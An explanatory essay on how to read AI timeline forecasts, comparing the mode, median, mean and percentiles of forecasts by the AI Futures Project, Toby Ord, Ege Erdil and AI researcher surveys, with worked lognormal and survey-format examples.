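# How to evaluate short AI timeline forecasts: medians, most likely years and percentiles

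## What an AI timeline forecast states

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability or have a defined effect on the world. The event might be AI becoming able to replace the best human AI researchers, or machines outperforming people at every kind of work. Nobody knows when such an event will happen, so a forecaster's view is a probability distribution, which gives a probability for each future year and for the possibility that the event never happens. In conversation and in the press, people usually reduce this distribution to a single year.

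A forecast can lose important detail when it is reported. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Many media outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, as the Oxford researcher Toby Ord observed in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026). They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians (the dates by which they gave a 50% chance) were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of them on Astral Codex Ten, gave Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, as 2028. The same post advised readers to treat the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about 80% of the ways events might go. That is about the 20th percentile if outcomes are ordered from earliest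 to latest. The same forecast can therefore have a most likely year of 2027, a median of 2028 or later, and about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as they do in the story.

A complete forecast includes a milestone, a probability for every date (including "never"), any conditions those probabilities depend on, and the date it was made. The milestone needs to be an event defined clearly enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened. The date of the forecast matters because forecasters revise their estimates, sometimes by years within a few months.

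Conditions are the easiest part of a forecast to leave out. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, issued new forecasts on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also call for an industry-wide pause in the same post, so they hope the condition will not hold. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives 60% to arrival in 2027 without a slowdown, 10% with one, and a 25% chance that a slowdown happens. The unconditional probability is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%. The 60% and 47.5% figures reflect the same opinion of the technology, but only the one that assumes no slowdown makes arrival in 2027 more likely than not.

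### Reading dates off a curve

The table below shows a complete forecast for an unnamed milestone, as a forecaster might have written it at the end of 2026. The numbers are invented.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 13% | 41% |
| 2030 | 9% | 50% |
| 2031 | 7% | 57% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 77% |
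| 2037–2050 | 11% | 88% |
| After 2050 | 7% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | – |

The right-hand column is a running total of the middle one. Plotted against time, it gives the cumulative curve, which never falls because a milestone reached by one year has also been reached by every later year. If the forecaster gives some probability to the milestone never being reached, the curve levels off below 100%, here at 95%.

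Most summary figures come from the running total. It reaches 10% at the end of 2027, which is the 10th percentile, and 50% at the end of 2030, which is the median. It passes 90% after 2050, so the 80% interval, the span from the 10th to the 90th percentile, runs from the end of 2027 to some time after 2050. A fixed-date probability is a single entry in the column, such as 41% by the end of 2029.

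The most likely year, or mode, comes from the middle column and is 2028, at 18%. (The 20% for 2032–2036 is larger but covers five years, at about 4% each.) The running total at the end of 2028 is only 28%, so a forecaster who names 2028 as the most likely year also thinks it 72% likely that the milestone won't be reached by the end of that year.

Real forecasts often have this lopsided shape. Ord's essay for Forethought describes Kokotajlo's early 2026 probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The date of a forecast also matters. By November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the update were giving a 35–65% chance that essentially the same milestone would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo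 had earlier put that chance below 27%.

### The milestones

Five milestones come up again and again in this literature, and their names are a poor guide to how demanding they are.

- Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company, if it had to give up either AI coding or its human programmers, would let the programmers go. The definition is that of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.
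- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI, as Lifland and colleagues put it.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), from the same group, is AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It could automate all white-collar work.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. A detailed one comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.
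- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the term in the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers. It means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

AC and SAR are both defined by which of two losses a company would prefer. A company might rather lose its engineers than its AI even while the engineers are still useful, so reaching either milestone doesn't mean that people have nothing left to contribute.

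Reaching some milestones implies reaching others. AI research is a cognitive task, so an AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should also be able to replace top AI researchers, and a consistent forecaster will not date TED-AI before SAR. HLMI covers every task, including plumbing and surgery, so its date depends on robots in a way that SAR's does not. Neither TED-AI nor the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI implies the other. TED-AI requires greater skill, but the Institute's AGI must be commercially available, which would exclude a TED-AI that a company kept for its own use. The Institute also asked its panelists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and that date includes the time it takes to convince them.

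Forecasts for neighboring milestones may be only months apart. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for AC at mid-2028, and in August Kokotajlo gave even odds of SAR before 2029. The same forecasters may place other milestones about two decades apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and expected AGI in 2050. Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, gave median dates of 2028 and 2047. If these answers were reported separately as "AI timelines", readers could easily think they came from groups that disagreed.

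A forecast of "AGI" barely identifies a date unless it defines the term. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that frontier AI already qualified. The Institute's post sets the bar for its milestone at the 90th percentile in the main text but at top human performance in a footnote. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord listed 14 common mistakes, including forecasting very different things under the same words.

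### Model outputs and final forecasts

Many forecasters start with a model and use the date it produces as one input to their forecast. The AI Futures Project's November update uses several such dates, all for SAR. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill in judging which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027, depending on whether the projection allowed for uncertainty in its inputs. An exponential projection of staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The group also has a fuller simulation, the AI Futures Model. It kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, a figure it derived from a report by the evaluation organization METR. The median date in those futures was February 2027, and it moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

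Lifland and colleagues' all-things-considered forecast, the view that remains after a forecaster adjusts for what the models omit, was that SAR will likely arrive at some point in 2027. February 2027 is the result of one run of one model under one filter, not the group's forecast. They did not simply adopt any of these dates because they saw problems with the methods behind them. They thought the simple projections were too slow in one respect, since these leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring, and that the staff's self-reports might be too optimistic. The simulation also had a weakness, since less than three months earlier even its most aggressive version had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred.

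### Current forecasts side by side

A forecast is short-horizon if it places much of its probability within about five years of the day it was made. The meaning of the older label "short timelines" has changed too much for the label to be very useful. Ord recalls that before ChatGPT it meant something like 10 to 20 years. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are short-horizon by the five-year measure, but Ord's is not, because it gives "transformative AI" about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. The term is loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

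In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel abandoned his earlier guess that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Two weeks later, he hosted a podcast discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects a longer wait. Their numbers come from that discussion (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

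| Forecaster | Milestone | Statistic | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues), Nov 2026 | SAR | "Likely", no figure | During 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, Nov 2026 | TED-AI | Fixed-date probability, 35–65% | Before 2028 | Presumably the same |
| Dwarkesh Patel, Nov 2026 | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Expected date, no probability | Within a couple of years | None stated |
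| Dwarkesh Patel, Nov 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | Expected date, no probability | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None stated |
| Ege Erdil, speaking to Patel, Nov 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | Fixed-date probability, about 20% | Before 2029 | None stated |
| Ege Erdil, speaking to Patel, Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median | 2040 | None stated |
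| Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, Mar 2026 | Transformative AI | Median, with 80% interval | 2038 (2029 to about 2126) | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, June 2026 | AGI, by agreement of most panelists | Median | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, June 2026 | AGI, by agreement of most panelists | Median | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |

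These people's dates are more than 20 years apart, but a fair amount of that gap doesn't come from disagreement. Erdil gave both "20% before 2029" and "2040" on the same day, and someone who heard only the first would form a very different impression from someone who heard only the second. Patel's "by 2030" could be a median or a date by which Patel is nearly sure.

The Institute's medians need an adjustment in the other direction. They hold only if AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gives 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Their conditional 75% mark, 2065, becomes 60%. The unconditional median therefore falls between those years, probably in the later 2050s. (Multiplying one panel median by another is rough, but it will do for this purpose.)

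Forecasts are easier to compare when they cover the same milestone and date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at slightly under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. Their probabilities may differ by only a few percentage points.

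Kokotajlo and Erdil differ by more. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives over 50%. Their odds differ by a factor of more than four (one to four versus better than even). According to Patel, the two agreed that this was not a huge difference, and it may not be for deciding whether society needs a plan. Erdil attributes the difference to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI systems with a roughly fixed stock of computing power and data could keep improving AI until they made something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too thin to support high confidence. Better definitions would not settle this, because the two disagree about how AI research works.

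The widest gap is between the AI Futures Project and the Institute's experts. The experts give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% overall. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI, which requires greater skill, before 2028. Part of the gap reflects differences in timing and in what was being forecast. The experts answered in April and May, months before the METR report that most influenced the AI Futures forecasters. Their AGI must be on sale at a tolerable price and convince a majority of the panel, and their forecast does not exclude the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. These differences could plausibly account for several years, but reconciling the forecasts would take well over a decade, which is too much to attribute to wording.

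## How the mode, median, mean and percentiles of one forecast differ

The invented forecast in the first table has 2028 as its most likely year and the end of 2030 as its median. Real forecasts usually have the two in that order, because the event can't happen before today but could happen decades or even centuries from now. The probability is concentrated near the present and trails off into a long late tail, a shape that statisticians call right-skewed. The most likely date falls where the probability is concentrated, and the median falls later because the tail holds a good share of the probability. The mean, or probability-weighted average date, is later still, because very late outcomes raise an average more than slightly late ones do.

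In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra each drew a distribution for when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but Ord points out in an essay for Forethought that all three curves had this same shape, stretched by different amounts.

Economic limits can lengthen a forecast's tail of late dates. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a technical supplement to *AI 2027*, assumed that the growth of computing power would slow by half from 2029, because investment could not keep rising at the same rate unless AI had mastered coding by then. Any work left after that would take longer. The AI Futures Project similarly told a reader of its blog that compute and human labor grow more slowly the further ahead one projects, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

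### A lognormal example

The lognormal distribution is a simple curve with this shape. A forecaster who uses it expresses uncertainty about the waiting time as a factor rather than a number of years, so taking more than twice as long as the median is exactly as likely as taking less than half as long. The curve has two inputs, the median, m, and the spread, σ (sigma). In this example, m is 4 years and σ is 1.1, so a typical error multiplies or divides the waiting time by e^1.1, or about 3. The forecaster therefore gives a probability of about two in three to arrival between 1.3 and 12 years from now.

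| Statistic | Formula | Years from now | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | m × e^(−1.28σ) | 1.0 | 10% |
| Mode | m × e^(−σ²) | 1.2 | 14% |
| Median | m | 4.0 | 50% |
| Mean | m × e^(σ²/2) | 7.3 | 71% |
| 90th percentile | m × e^(1.28σ) | 16.4 | 90% |

The last column is Φ(ln(t/m)/σ), where t is the number of years from now and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate. At the mode, this equals Φ(−σ), or 14%.

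All five rows describe the same forecast. A forecaster could truthfully report "a little over a year", "4 years" or "7 years", depending on the statistic. Even the best of these numbers gives little information on its own. Ord suspects that almost everyone who hears "4 years" takes it to mean something like "between 3 and 5 years", but in this example the chance of arrival in that range is 18%.

The mode is so early because the uncertainty is multiplicative. The second year from now covers a doubling of the waiting time, from 1 year to 2, while the eleventh covers an increase of only a tenth, from 10 years to 11. An early year therefore covers a much wider range of factors than a late one, which makes the curve peak earlier.

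If the forecaster keeps the median at 4 years but becomes less sure of it, so that σ rises from 1.1 to 1.5, the mode moves from 1.2 years to about five months and the mean moves from 7.3 years to 12.3. The "most likely date" is now much closer, even though the forecaster has learned nothing that favors an early date. The choice between mode, median and mean matters for AI timelines because the forecasters are so uncertain. If σ were only 0.3, the three would be 3.7, 4.0 and 4.2 years, and it would hardly matter which one the forecaster quoted.

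(The order of mode, then median, then mean is a property of the lognormal and of many similar curves. It isn't a law. A forecaster who expects either a breakthrough within two years or a wait of several decades has a curve with two peaks, and the higher peak could be the late one.)

### Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026

The example is close to a real forecast, Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for TED-AI, which has a mode of 2028, a median of 2030 and a 90th percentile some time after 2050. Ord also splits the forecast's probability by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in all later terms together.

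Ord counts the median as four years away. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts it more exactly in December 2030, nearly five years from the start of 2026. The lognormal in the table therefore has a median of 5 years, with σ still at 1.1. Two of Kokotajlo's figures come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), where on December 30, 2025 he gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still no AGI in 2050.

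| Arrival by | Lognormal, median 5 years | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 7% | 9% |
| January 2029 (end of the current term) | 32% | 28% |
| January 2033 | 62% | 63% |
| January 2037 | 76% | 76% |
| End of 2050 | 93% | 94% in Kokotajlo's text, under 90% in Ord's description |

The lognormal fits Kokotajlo's distribution well from 2033 on and less closely before that. The lognormal peaks in mid-2027, whereas Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028 and has less probability before 2029.

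The two versions of the last figure don't agree. If Kokotajlo gives only 6% to no AGI by 2050, the 90th percentile has to fall before 2050, not after it. Kokotajlo was using "AGI" loosely for a bundle of milestones, and Ord may have been describing a plotted curve that didn't quite match the round numbers in the text. Either would explain a difference of a few percentage points, which can move a percentile in the far tail by a decade or more.

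This distribution is useful here for its shape, but it no longer represents Kokotajlo's view. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. In August Lifland and colleagues made their forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already been assuming this and others had not thought much about it, so it is unclear whether the older curve assumes it.

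### The most likely year depends on how time is divided

Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2028, falls in the current presidential term, but the most likely term is the next one, by 35% to 28%. The next term has the higher total because it lasts four years, while the current term had only about three left at the start of 2026. The average probability per year is slightly higher in the current term, at a little over 9% compared with a little under 9% in the next.

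In the lognormal example with a 4-year median, the most likely bin depends on how time is divided. With one-year bins, it is the second year from now, at 16%. With two-year bins, it is the first bin, covering the next two years, at 26%. If each bin is twice as long as the one before (1 to 2 years, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and 8 to 16), the most likely bins are the two on either side of the median, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8 years, at 24% each. Doubling bins are a natural choice for someone whose uncertainty is about factors, and they move the peak from 1.2 years to 4 years, while the median stays at 4 years with any choice of bins.

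Even with ordinary calendar years, a mode can be hard to determine. In May 2025 Lifland revised the two models behind the *AI 2027* timelines and published several statistics for each version. Both models forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One model extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The other started from the date when AI would max out a test of AI research skills, then added the time needed to close the gaps between that test and real work.

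| Model | Version | 10th percentile | Modal year | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | April 2025 | October 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | 2039 |
| Task length | May 2025 | April 2026 | 2027 | February 2029 | 2052 |
| Test and gaps | April 2025 | December 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | After 2050 |
| Test and gaps | May 2025 | February 2026 | 2027 and 2028 about equal | March 2030 | 2095 |

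In the last two rows the median moved by 15 months, while the modal year went from 2027 to a tie between 2027 and 2028. Someone who followed only the modal year would have seen almost no change. When two years are this close, luck can also decide which one is the mode. Lifland measured the effect of each revision with 5,000 simulated futures. If two years each have a true chance of 10%, one can easily come out 30 futures ahead of the other, and a different set of random numbers could then give a different modal year.

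### "Never" leaves the forecast without a mean

A forecast has no mean arrival date if it gives any probability to the milestone never arriving, because that outcome has no date to average. Even a 0.1% chance of "never" makes the mean waiting time infinite.

A chance of "never" affects the other statistics less. Suppose the forecaster in the example gives 5% to "never" and spreads the remaining 95% over dates in the same proportions as before. The mode stays the same and the 10th percentile barely moves. The median rises from 4.0 years to 4.3, and the 90th percentile from 16 years to 24. A forecast that gives "never" 10% or more has no 90th percentile, and one that gives it 50% or more has no median either.

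A forecaster can still give a mean by making it conditional on the event happening, as in "7.3 years, if it happens at all". But this mean depends heavily on the latest outcomes, which are the part of the forecast with the least evidence behind it. In the lognormal example, the latest tenth of outcomes, those more than 16 years away, account for 43% of the mean. Two forecasters who agreed on everything up to 2040 could have very different means because they made different guesses about the 2060s.

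### Running a model at its median inputs

A forecasting model turns inputs, such as how fast AI's abilities are doubling and how good they need to become, into a date. Forecasters usually handle uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input from the range the forecaster considers plausible, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The median of the resulting dates is the model's median forecast. A quicker method is to run the model once with every input set to its median. The AI Futures Project lists the resulting date as a separate statistic in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and warns that it sometimes differs significantly from the simulated median.

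With a single input, the two methods agree as long as raising the input always moves the date in the same direction. They can disagree when several inputs interact. Suppose either of two independent routes would be enough to reach a milestone, and the waiting time for each follows the lognormal with a median of 4 years. A single run at the medians gives 4 years, since both routes finish then. But the milestone arrives when the faster route succeeds, and there is a good chance that at least one is quick, so the true median is 2.2 years.

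The single run gives a date that is too late here, but it usually gives one that is too early when a model has steps that must happen one after another. A large model contains both kinds of structure, so nobody can tell the direction of the error without running the simulation.

Some inputs don't have a useful middle value either. In the original task-length model, Lifland gave a 45% probability to steady doubling, 45% to doublings that each take less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take longer. With the other inputs at their medians, according to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, the model gives January 2027 if the doublings speed up and September 2028 if they stay steady, a difference of 20 months. The April 2025 simulations, which mixed all three patterns, had a median of August 2027. In other models, a single run with median inputs gives nearly the same date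 as the median of many simulations. For example, accounting for the uncertainty in the inputs changed one of the November 2026 projections by Lifland and colleagues by only two months.

The new model from December 2025 gives December 2031 at median inputs. The like-for-like comparison is with one of the old model's single-run dates, and the difference is between 3.25 and 5 years. Several newspapers instead subtracted the 2027 of *AI 2027*, which was a modal year, and called the result a delay.

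### Stories built from the most likely next step

A writer who tries to make a scenario realistic by repeatedly adding whatever is most likely to happen next can produce a poor guide to the future as a whole, even if they correctly identify the most likely event at each step.

Suppose a milestone requires three stages in sequence, and each has the same chance of finishing at any moment, however long it has already lasted. The time each stage takes then follows an exponential distribution, which we assume has a mean of one year. Its probability density is highest at zero, so the most likely moment for a stage to finish is right after it starts. The median is ln 2, or about 0.69 years. If the stages are independent, their total time in years has density t²e^(−t)/2, which peaks at 2 years.

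| Statistic | Added up over the three stages | For the total time |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0 years | 2 years |
| Median | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |
| Mean | 3 years | 3 years |

Adding the most likely lengths of the three stages gives a total of zero years. Adding their medians gives 2.1 years, but the chance that all three stages will be finished by then is only 34%. A stage can finish at most 0.69 years before its median but can overrun it by any amount, so the overruns outweigh the early finishes. Means don't have this problem, because the sum of the stages' means is always the mean of the total.

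The size of the error depends on how closely the stages are linked. If one slow stage meant that the others would be equally slow, the medians would add up correctly too, and 2.1 years would be the right median for the total. Lifland and Jurkovic's model with the test and the gaps lies between that case and fully independent stages, because it gives its seven successive gaps a positive correlation of 0.7. Lifland's medians for those gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The individual gaps are extremely skewed. For the gap between working with and without outside feedback, Lifland's median was 6 months and the 80% interval ran from 0.8 to 45 months. By the lognormal formulas, that gap has a mode of about two weeks and a mean of about 21 months. Lifland and Jurkovic simulated the total instead of adding up the medians, so their published distributions avoid the error.

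The step-by-step method also leaves out surprises. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland called a list of the most likely thing at each point "a bit degenerate". The example was an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any one month, so a writer who always chooses the likelier option never includes it. But the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52%. A story that included none of ten such independent events would almost certainly be wrong, even though each month in it would look sensible.

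Leaving out surprises can make a story too slow, if the surprise is a breakthrough, or too fast, if it is a war or chip shortage, so the error has no consistent direction.

Choices unrelated to dates can have the same bin problem as the modal year. Say that a forecaster gives a 40% chance to AI ending up with the goals its developers intended, and 10% to each of six other sets of goals. The most likely single outcome is that the developers succeed, but the forecaster thinks they will probably fail. A writer has to decide on the broad question before picking a detail. Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team tried to do this by choosing what they thought most likely on the high-level points and then filling in details they knew were improbable. Lifland put the specific goals that the story gives its AIs at perhaps 10% or 20%.

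The overall timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and the team kept it after that median had moved later. They did not get 2027 by adding up the most likely length of each stage. *AI 2027* was therefore not a pure example of the step-by-step method, and the three-stage calculation is a weaker criticism of its dates than it may seem. The lack of surprises is a fairer complaint, and Lifland largely accepts it, saying that the team probably should have included more. But critics could then have singled out each strange event as implausible.

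### Choosing a statistic

For a decision with a deadline, the most useful number is the probability of arrival by that date. Ord considered whether to write another book, which would take about five years to have an effect. Ord's forecast gave about a one in five chance that transformative AI would arrive first, so the book kept about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord's median of 2038 isn't enough to work out this probability, because forecasts with the same median can give different probabilities for the same date. If two forecasters both have a median of 4 years, but one has a σ of 1.1 and the other 0.3, the first gives a 26% chance of arrival within two years and the second gives 1%.

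The 10th percentile is useful to people who must be ready before the milestone arrives and can tolerate only a small risk of being late. The 90th percentile is useful for judging how long a plan or an institution may have to last. In December 2025, Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the full automation of coding were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085, or about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years away. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile equals the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median, but here the ratios are about 4 and 9. Ord's percentiles for transformative AI, at 3, 12 and 100 years, have almost the same proportions. Both forecasts have longer upper tails than a lognormal, and the 90th percentile is largely a matter of judgment. With Lifland's inputs, the model's 90th percentile was 2062, and Lifland moved it to 2085 mainly to allow for what the model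 might have missed.

The median is the best single number for comparing forecasters or following one forecaster over time. It doesn't depend on the choice of bins, a small chance of "never" hardly affects it, and disagreements about the 2060s don't affect it at all. (It is also the guess with the smallest average error in years, whereas the mean has the smallest average squared error.)

The mean is rarely the right choice for a timeline. Its one proper use is to estimate the total cost of a program that costs the same amount every year until the milestone arrives. The expected total is the annual cost multiplied by the mean waiting time. In practice a budget has an end date, so the expected total stays finite even if the milestone might never arrive. With funding capped at 30 years, the lognormal example gives an expected 6.6 years of spending, or 7.8 years if there is a 5% chance that the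 milestone never arrives.

The mode is useful mainly for choosing a year in which to set a detailed story, because no other year is more likely. Anyone who quotes a modal year should also give the width of the bins and the chance of arrival by then. Readers are unlikely to mistake "most likely 2028, with a 27% chance by then" for a prediction that something will happen in 2028.

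## How asking for dates or for probabilities changes the answer

Two medians are comparable only if the forecasters answered the same kind of question. A questioner can name a probability and ask for a date ("By what year is there a 50% chance?") or name a date and ask for a probability ("What is the chance within 20 years?"). In surveys of AI researchers, this choice has changed the median waiting time by a factor of about two. The answers should agree, because both are points on the same cumulative curve. Someone whose 50% date is 20 years away should answer "50%" to the second question.

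One person can give two different forecasts depending on the question. In an invented example, someone asks a researcher for the dates by which the chance of arrival reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The researcher imagines how the work might go and answers 5, 15 and 40 years. A week later, someone asks the researcher for the chance of arrival within 15 years. The researcher now thinks about what has to go right. Investment must hold up (80%), chips must then keep improving (80%), and today's methods must also be good enough (60%). Multiplying these gives 38%, compared with 50% the week before. The same reasoning gives 6% instead of 10% for 5 years, and 65% instead of 90% for 40.

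| Years from now | Chance implied by the dates | Chance given directly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 6% |
| 15 | 50% | 38% |
| 40 | 90% | 65% |

The first curve has a median of 15 years. Joining the last two points of the second curve with a straight line gives a median of about 26 years, even though the researcher learned nothing about AI between the two answers.

Some surveys use only one format, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes two of them. Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI for the dates at which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Etzioni asked fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive and offered four answers, so the survey didn't record anyone's median date. Of the fellows who replied, none chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10–25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose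 "never".

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has compared the two formats in several large surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey from October 2023. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. They randomly assigned half the respondents to questions about dates and half to questions about probabilities, and each person kept the same format throughout. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar beliefs, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

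The date group gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. The probability group gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%. These medians come from the raw answers published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

The two groups' answers conflict even without curve fitting. The date group's median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away, so half of that group must think arrival within 20 years is at least 50% likely. The probability group's median answer for 20 years was 30%. That group reached 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years, both twice as late as the date group.

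After fitting and averaging the individual curves, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point at 17 years (roughly 2040) for the group asked for dates and 34 years (roughly 2057) for the group asked for probabilities. The survey's well-known figure of 2047 combines the two formats with equal weight.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) objected that nobody had statistically tested the format effect in the first of these surveys, held in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) tested it in a separate survey of 296 researchers, most of whom answered in late 2019. This survey used a less demanding milestone, AI that does more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. People who answered with dates gave timelines 57% shorter than people who answered with probabilities. In a regression that also included demographic differences,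 the format was the only significant predictor. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one team's definition, although Zhang and colleagues borrowed the two formats from the AI Impacts survey.

Answers still vary more between individual researchers than between the two formats. In the 2023 group asked for dates, the 15th and 85th percentile answers for a 50% chance of HLMI were 7 and 50 years, a factor of about seven.

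### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave only three points, so Grace and colleagues estimated the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve much like the lognormal, to each person's answers. They then took the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each future year.

A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, while the curve fitted to their answers implied 99.98%. But most fits were acceptable, and replacing them with curves that passed through all three points barely changed the aggregate.

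The averaging matters more, especially for early dates. The published aggregate reaches a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, but the median respondent's 10% date was 2028 in one question format and 2033 in the other. Averaging probabilities gives a confident minority a lot of influence. If one researcher in ten is certain that HLMI will arrive by 2027 and the other nine think it impossible, the average is 10%. Similarly, in the group asked for probabilities, the mean answer for arrival within ten years was 18%, while the median was 10%. "Researchers give a 10% chance by 2027" therefore describes the average of their curves, and a typical researcher gave less.

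Adamczewski took the median of the individual probabilities instead, though with very low confidence that this was an improvement. This makes the combined curve steeper, with less probability on both very early and very late dates, but it changes the 50% year for HLMI very little. Zhang and colleagues used a third method, taking the median of each gamma input, because earlier research suggested that this was more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. They also pointed out that gamma curves always reach 100% in the end and so can't represent a belief that the milestone may never arrive.

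The AI Impacts team recorded date answers of "never" as 100 million years, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years.

### Tasks and occupations

That answer came from a second question, about "full automation of labor", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. The definition of HLMI is the same except that it refers to every task. For both questions, they told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

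A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. According to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Grace meant "task" to be broad enough to include whole occupations. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should then come no earlier than full automation of labor, but researchers put it decades earlier.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
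|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 years away | 122 years away | 77 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which had 352 respondents. The last comes from a survey that AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580 of them. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team drew its sample.

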